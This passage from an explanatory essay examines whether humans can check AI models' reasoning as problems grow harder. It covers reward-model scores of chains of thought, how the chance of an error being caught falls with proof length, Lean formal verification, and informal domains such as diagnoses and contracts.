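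However, preference training may not reward the parts of clarity that matter for checking. Roytburg and colleagues used two open reward models, both trained on people's preferences, to score the chains of thought in their study. On problems that all 12 large models had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility. This is weak evidence about the answers users see, because the reward models were small and scored reasoning that users wouldn't normally read. Still, the result fits Tao's description of writing that has perfect grammar but passes quickly over the hard part.

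The other possibility is that checking gets harder because the problems do, however well models write. Suppose a reader has a 99 per cent chance of correctly judging each step of a solution, and the steps are independent. The chance of judging every step correctly is about 90 per cent for a solution of ten steps, but only about 5 per cent for one of 300:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

Real readers can recheck a doubtful step, and a good proof's structure helps them notice errors. But clear sentences don't remove the effect of length or supply knowledge that the reader lacks. Brown's difficulty with the olympiad proofs and the small models' difficulty with GPQA both suggest this.

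In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean avoid some of these problems by letting a computer verify a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to check the steps by eye. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question, and Tao would regard a verified proof that no human can explain as incomplete. But for establishing only that a result is correct, formal verification is much stronger than any small trained verifier.

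Formal verification doesn't extend to most of what people ask chatbots. Wei told Sequoia Capital that far more of the world can be approached with informal reasoning than can be formalised. Lean can't check a diagnosis or a contract, so a patient or client has to rely on the written explanation, another expert or another model.

The two possibilities are compatible, and the evidence so far favours a mixture. Strong models can already write clearly when developers want them to, so the garbled solutions of 2024 are probably manageable. It is much less certain whether readers can catch a subtle mistake in a clear answer to a hard question, which is the ability the 2024 training was supposed to protect.
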